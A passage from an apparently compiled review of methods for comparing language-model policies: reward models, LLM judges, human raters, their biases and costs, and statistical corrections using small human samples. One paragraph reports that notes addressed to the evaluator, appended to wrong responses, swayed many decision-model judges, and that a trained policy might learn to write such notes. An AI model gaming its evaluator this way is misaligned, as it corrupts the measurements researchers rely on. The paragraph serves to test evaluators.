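The judges' results are also much closer together on MT-Bench than on JudgeBench, where they range from 65% to 96%. A cap on scores from human disagreement would have this effect, because it would hide differences between good judges. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth by κ on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, so a judge that predicts preferences well may be poor at checking correctness.

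Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter*, tested judges that rate one text at a time. Ten people rated each sentence for sentiment and 15 rated each for toxicity, on a scale from 1 to 7. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures the raters' agreement (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), was 0.86 for sentiment and 0.68 for toxicity. The judges were also less accurate on toxicity. Their typical error on a single sentence exceeded half a point in 83% of judge designs for toxicity, compared with 3% for sentiment. But across both tasks, the average rating was off by only 0.11 points, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out.

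The same study found that judges were 96.5% accurate at marking answers to hard questions, but the task was made easier by showing them the correct answer. For 553 of the 600 items, the researchers also took the judges' own near-unanimous verdict as the correct mark.

### Biases and false reassurance

Judges' bias towards longer answers may have declined, but the evidence conflicts. Norman and colleagues found a correlation of at most 0.01 between the difference in length and the verdict for any of the 21 judges. That is surprisingly low, since people tend to prefer longer answers. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, found a clear effect on RM-Bench, where GPT-5.6 without reasoning lost 11 points of accuracy when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style. RM-Bench is the stronger test because it separates style from quality.

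Judges can also favour their own answers, or those of policies that learned from them, as in the preference leakage experiments. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) explains how a related problem can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge marks 100 yes-or-no questions using its own answers, of which 84 are right. Model A gets the same 84 right plus 4 more, and model B gets them right plus 8 more. The judge marks every extra correct answer as wrong and every mistake it shares with a model as right, so it gives A 96 and B 92, although B is better. In the paper's experiment, Llama 3 70B, which is 79% accurate on a large multiple-choice test, marked ten leading models and ranked them very differently from their true order.

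A panel of judges from different developers reduces self-preference, according to earlier work that Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite. But the judges can still share errors.

A judge can be highly repeatable without being accurate. When Norman and colleagues ran the same comparisons several times, Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, where 1 means that it always gave the same verdict. It also had the strongest position bias of the judges and was one of the least accurate on JudgeBench. A judge that always picked the first response would be perfectly repeatable but useless. Perfect repeatability doesn't show that a reward model is accurate either.

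A judge's verdicts also depend on details that papers may treat as minor. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that changing only the rating scale could move the average rating by up to 0.93 points out of 7. Judges tended to overrate toxicity on a scale from −3 to 3, perhaps because they read zero as "neutral" rather than as the midpoint. Changing the judge made the largest difference overall, and lowering the reasoning effort made almost none.

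### How much judge size matters

*DriveRX* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared judges of different sizes for a model that answers questions about driving scenes. Three people rated each of 300 answers using the same rubric as the judges. GPT-4o's scores correlated with the average human score at 0.83, Qwen2.5-72B's at 0.81, and Qwen2.5-7B's at 0.50. With 300 answers, the 95% interval is about 0.77 to 0.85 for Qwen2.5-72B and 0.41 to 0.58 for Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen2.5-7B is clearly worse, but the gap between the two best judges could be chance.

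The researchers used Qwen2.5-72B both to train their policy and to score it on their set of hard questions, so those scores were not independent of training. On the main benchmark, they used GPT-3.5 as the judge, and its correlation with human judgments was only 0.66.

Very small language models often fail as judges because they don't reliably produce a verdict in the requested format. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tested 37 general language models on tasks such as detecting harmful advice and dropped seven for this reason, mostly models with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer. Only one of the remaining models with 8 billion parameters or fewer was accurate enough to reach the final round. A single person labelled the answers, so the study can't show how much of the remaining error was human disagreement. A reward model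 avoids the formatting problem because its only output is a number.

Newer judges can match much larger ones. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report*, tested three Qwen judges that scored responses for helpfulness before choosing one to supply preferences for DPO training.

| Judge | JudgeBench | RewardBench 2 | RewardBench 2, Ties only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77.5% | 76.1% | 76.0% |
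| Qwen3.5-35B | 79.1% | 65.5% | 44.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 84.0% | 76.5% | 87.1% |

The 27-billion-parameter judge matched or beat the 235-billion-parameter one on average and needed one computing node instead of four. Total parameter counts exaggerate the difference in size, because the largest model uses only about 22 billion parameters for each token and the 35-billion-parameter one uses about 3 billion. But the largest judge was still better at factuality, safety and staying on topic, and the 27-billion-parameter judge made up the difference mainly on Ties.

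Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Qwen reward model is much smaller but does equally well on this benchmark, averaging 78.2% over the same six categories. However, judges improve a great deal with better prompts and repeated scoring. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) tested GPT-5.4 without reasoning on RewardBench 2, leaving out Ties. It was right 71.7% of the time when it scored each response once, and 81.5% when they averaged eight scores. Adding one sentence about what mattered in each category raised this to 83.6%, and the best configuration, which used a smaller and cheaper model, reached 85.8%. With the same weighting of categories, the Skywork reward models would score about 85% at 8 billion parameters and 70.5% at 0.6 billion.

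Part of the gain from averaging came from breaking ties. The judges gave whole-number scores from 1 to 10, and the researchers counted a tie for first place as an error. These ties occurred on 20% of prompts when each response was scored once and on 4.5% when each was scored eight times. A reward model's scores have many decimal places and no random variation, so ties are rare and averaging repeated scores doesn't help. The extra sentence also relied on knowing each prompt's category, which a benchmark provides but real users don't.

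These results cover individual responses. When Frick and colleagues ranked whole policies, GPT-4o came closer to the human ranking than any of the reward models did.

### When fast decision models can replace judges

Subramanian's study focuses on decision models, which are classifiers like Jev that write no text. A decision model needs little compute because it reads its input once, as a reward model does, but it can also answer a new question without new training, as a judge can. The study compared 14 decision models with four generative judges from Anthropic and OpenAI.

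Five of the 14 were statistically indistinguishable from GPT-5.6 without reasoning on all five benchmarks that required choosing between responses. Reasoning still helped when the judge had to verify correctness. On JudgeBench, decision models scored between 67% and 85%, while GPT-5.6 with reasoning scored 93% and Claude Opus 5.5 95%.

Giving the decision models a reference answer closed most of this gap. GPT-5.6 wrote one short answer per prompt, and the decision model only had to check whether each response agreed with it. With this help, 11 of the 14 decision models scored between 90% and 93% on JudgeBench. The method is especially cheap when many responses share a prompt, as when a researcher compares several policies. Judging 16 responses cost $0.0051 with one reference answer and 16 calls to Jev, compared with $0.0827 for GPT-5.6 with reasoning. But the method needs a question with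 a definite answer, so it wouldn't help with the goldfish poem.

A test of small models suggests that lack of reasoning limits them as judges more than size does. Kev-4B, a decision model with 4 billion parameters, scored 68% on JudgeBench using a checklist of questions. A general model of the same size did about equally well on most benchmarks when it answered immediately, but it reached 84% on JudgeBench when it could reason first. With reasoning, it took a median of 117 seconds per verdict, compared with 0.7 seconds for Kev-4B. Small reward models, which also score responses without reasoning, may have the same limitation, but Subramanian didn't test any.

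Some decision models are easy to manipulate. When Subramanian added a note addressed to the evaluator at the end of the wrong response, five decision models changed less than 5% of their correct verdicts, and the other nine changed between 17% and 49%. A policy trained against a similar evaluator might learn to write such notes, so researchers should test for this weakness before using a decision model to compare policies.

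### Choosing an evaluator

The table compares the three evaluators on 2,000 prompts answered by two policies. The judge's cost assumes 1,500 tokens per comparison, each pair judged in both orders, short verdicts, and the April 2026 prices that Norman and colleagues list. The human cost assumes three raters per pair, three minutes per comparison, and the £9.95 an hour that Vaugrante and Hagendorff paid their participants.

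| | Reward model | Large-model judge | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Preferences like those in its training data | How well responses meet written criteria, as the model interprets them | What these particular people prefer, or what experts consider correct |
| Cost | Minutes on one GPU for an 8-billion-parameter model | About $1 to $30 | About £3,000, and more for experts |
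| Repeatability | Same score every time | High at temperature 0, but the provider may change the model | New raters give different numbers |
| Typical errors | Overrating familiar style, missing factual errors | Position, style, related models' output, wording of the prompt | Missed errors, differing standards |

A reward model is the better choice when a team has to score many checkpoints of many policies, the prompts resemble the model's training data, and the results must be reproducible years later. It costs slightly less than a cheap judge for a single comparison, and the savings grow with the number of policies. It also works well for a task it was built for, as specialised translation metrics show.

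A large-model judge is better than a reward model when the criteria are new or specific to the project, because a researcher can write them into the prompt instead of collecting thousands of comparisons. It is also better for checking difficult reasoning, provided it can reason before answering. Neither is a good choice if it supplied the training signal for one of the policies. Human raters should make the final comparison when the leading policies are close, or when a new method has changed the style of the responses so much that the automatic evaluators may not have been trained on anything similar.

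### Checking the evaluator on the policies' own responses

An evaluator's published accuracy doesn't show how accurately it scores the policies in a particular comparison. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge that agrees with the truth on a share r of cases can overrate or underrate a model by up to 1 − r. In the worst case it overrates one model and underrates the other, so its ranking is guaranteed to be right only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). That threshold is 30 percentage points at 85% agreement and 2 points at 99%.

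*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives a real example in which judges' errors differed between groups. Six LLM judges scored 860 student essays on four topics. On a random sample of 30 essays per topic, the judges' average score agreed with trained raters at a weighted κ of 0.66, conventionally called "substantial agreement". A standard test on the judges' scores found a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), but the trained raters' scores for all the essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). The judges had slightly overrated essays on one topic and underrated those on another.

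The same thing could happen if the four groups were policies trained with four alignment methods, and standard checks may not catch it. Norman and colleagues recommend measuring κ, swapping the order, repeating the runs and using at least two benchmarks before relying on a judge. These steps are sensible, but none of them uses responses from the policies being compared.

A direct way to check the evaluator's win rate is to have people compare the two policies' responses on a random sample of the prompts, without knowing which policy wrote which. Suppose they label 200 pairs and disagree with the evaluator on 60, which is 70% agreement. The error in the win rate depends on how those 60 disagreements split between the policies. If the evaluator wrongly favoured each policy 30 times, the errors cancel out and the win rate is right. If it wrongly favoured A 36 times and B 24 times, it overstated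 A's win rate by 12 out of 200, or 6 points.

Few researchers check large-model judges against human judgement. In an analysis of language-generation papers cited by Vaugrante and Hagendorff, fewer than 8% of the studies using such a judge explicitly validated it this way.

### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

A cheap evaluator can handle the clear cases and pass the doubtful ones to an expensive judge. Subramanian tried this with two decision models, Jev and pplx-decider, using Claude Opus 5.5 as the stronger judge. On LLMBar, which tests whether a judge picks the response that follows the instructions, sending 17% of the pairs to Opus gave the same accuracy as using Opus on every pair (91.7%). On JudgeBench, sending 41% gave 91.5% and sending 60% gave 92.3%, while Opus alone scored 94.4%.

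Sending uncertain cases to a larger model works only if the cheap evaluator's confidence helps identify its errors. In Subramanian's tests, a randomly chosen error had lower confidence than a randomly chosen correct verdict 71% to 90% of the time. Lail and Markham instead used the variation in a small judge's repeated scores for the same response, for which the figure was only 60%. With such a weak signal, sending cases to a larger model was a worse use of money than averaging several scores and adding the sentence of criteria.

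A reward model's predicted preference already provides a confidence signal, so a researcher could send the stronger judge every pair with a prediction between, say, 40% and 60%. This rule would miss confident mistakes, including many of the worst errors made by the Skywork reward model that greatly overrated the SimPO policy. The researcher should therefore also send the judge a random sample of the confident cases.

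### Correcting the average with a small human sample

Human labels can correct a win rate directly, without anyone having to work out why the evaluator is wrong. This method is called prediction-powered inference:

estimate = mean model score on all prompts + mean of (human − model) on the labelled prompts

Suppose a reward model gives policy A a win rate of 58% on 2,000 prompts. People label a random 200 of those prompts, and on that sample their win rate for A is 6 points lower than the reward model's. The estimated human win rate for A on all 2,000 prompts is then 58 − 6 = 52%.

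Most of the uncertainty comes from the human sample. If people and the reward model disagree on 60 of the 200 labelled pairs, as in the example above, the standard error is about 3.9 points for the 6-point correction but only 1.1 points for the reward model's average over 2,000 prompts. Allowing for the overlap between the two sets of prompts, the estimate has a standard error of 3.8 points and a 95% interval of about 44.5% to 59.5%. The interval for the uncorrected score would be 56% to 60%, which would wrongly suggest that A is clearly better.

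In this example, the correction does worse than ignoring the reward model. The 200 human labels alone give 52% with an interval of plus or minus 6.9 points, while the corrected estimate has plus or minus 7.5, because this reward model adds more noise than information. Dorner and colleagues describe a standard remedy, which is to take a weighted average of the corrected estimate and the plain human average. The best weight on the corrected estimate is

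λ = Cov(human, model) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(model))

where n is the number of labelled prompts and N the number of unlabelled ones. A useless evaluator gets a weight of zero, so with the best weight the result is never less precise than human labels alone. The table shows what 200 labels achieve in the example if the reward model agrees with people more or less often but still overstates the win rate by 6 points.

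| Agreement with people | Squared correlation | Simple correction | Weighted version | Equivalent number of human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.16 | ± 7.5 points | ± 6.4 points | 233 |
| 80% | 0.36 | ± 6.2 points | ± 5.7 points | 297 |
| 90% | 0.65 | ± 4.6 points | ± 4.5 points | 479 |

Arawjo recommends this kind of correction only if the squared correlation between the evaluator and people is at least about 0.4, and advises against using an evaluator if the value is below 0.2. In the essay example, the squared correlation was 0.42, so the correction made 30 human labels per topic about as informative as 47. It also removed the false difference between topics. When Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 different random samples of essays to label, the corrected test found a difference in 5% of them, the rate expected by chance.

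The labelled prompts must be a random sample. If people label only the pairs that are hard for the reward model, the correction will reflect its errors on those pairs and will be wrong for the rest. The cases sent to a stronger judge therefore can't also serve as the human sample unless the analysis accounts for how the researcher chose them.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead corrects for the judge's separate error rates and lets them vary between kinds of output. That could help if a reward model is accurate on short answers but not on long ones.

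### How few labels the correction can save

With unlimited unlabelled prompts, the weighted correction multiplies the value of each human label by

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the evaluator's verdicts and the human ones. Dorner and colleagues prove that if a judge is no more accurate at a task than the model it evaluates, ρ² can't exceed one half. The correction then at most doubles the value of the labels, however many responses the judge scores. In their experiments, larger savings were rare and appeared only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

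The savings are probably even smaller when the policies are similar. If policy A's true win rate is 52%, it takes about 2,400 human labels for the 95% confidence interval to exclude 50%. Adding a reward model that agrees with people on 70% of pairs would reduce that to about 2,000, whereas halving it would leave 1,200. Even 2,000 may be optimistic, since Meta's helpfulness reward model did little better than chance on responses of similar quality.

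Comparing several policies takes more labels, because the evaluator's bias can differ for each one. At 200 labels per pair, six policies would need 3,000. Researchers could reduce this number by labelling more of the close comparisons and fewer of the clear ones, but the usual correction assumes that earlier results don't influence which comparisons people label. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method so that researchers can use the votes collected so far to choose the next pair of models and still get valid intervals for the overall ranking.
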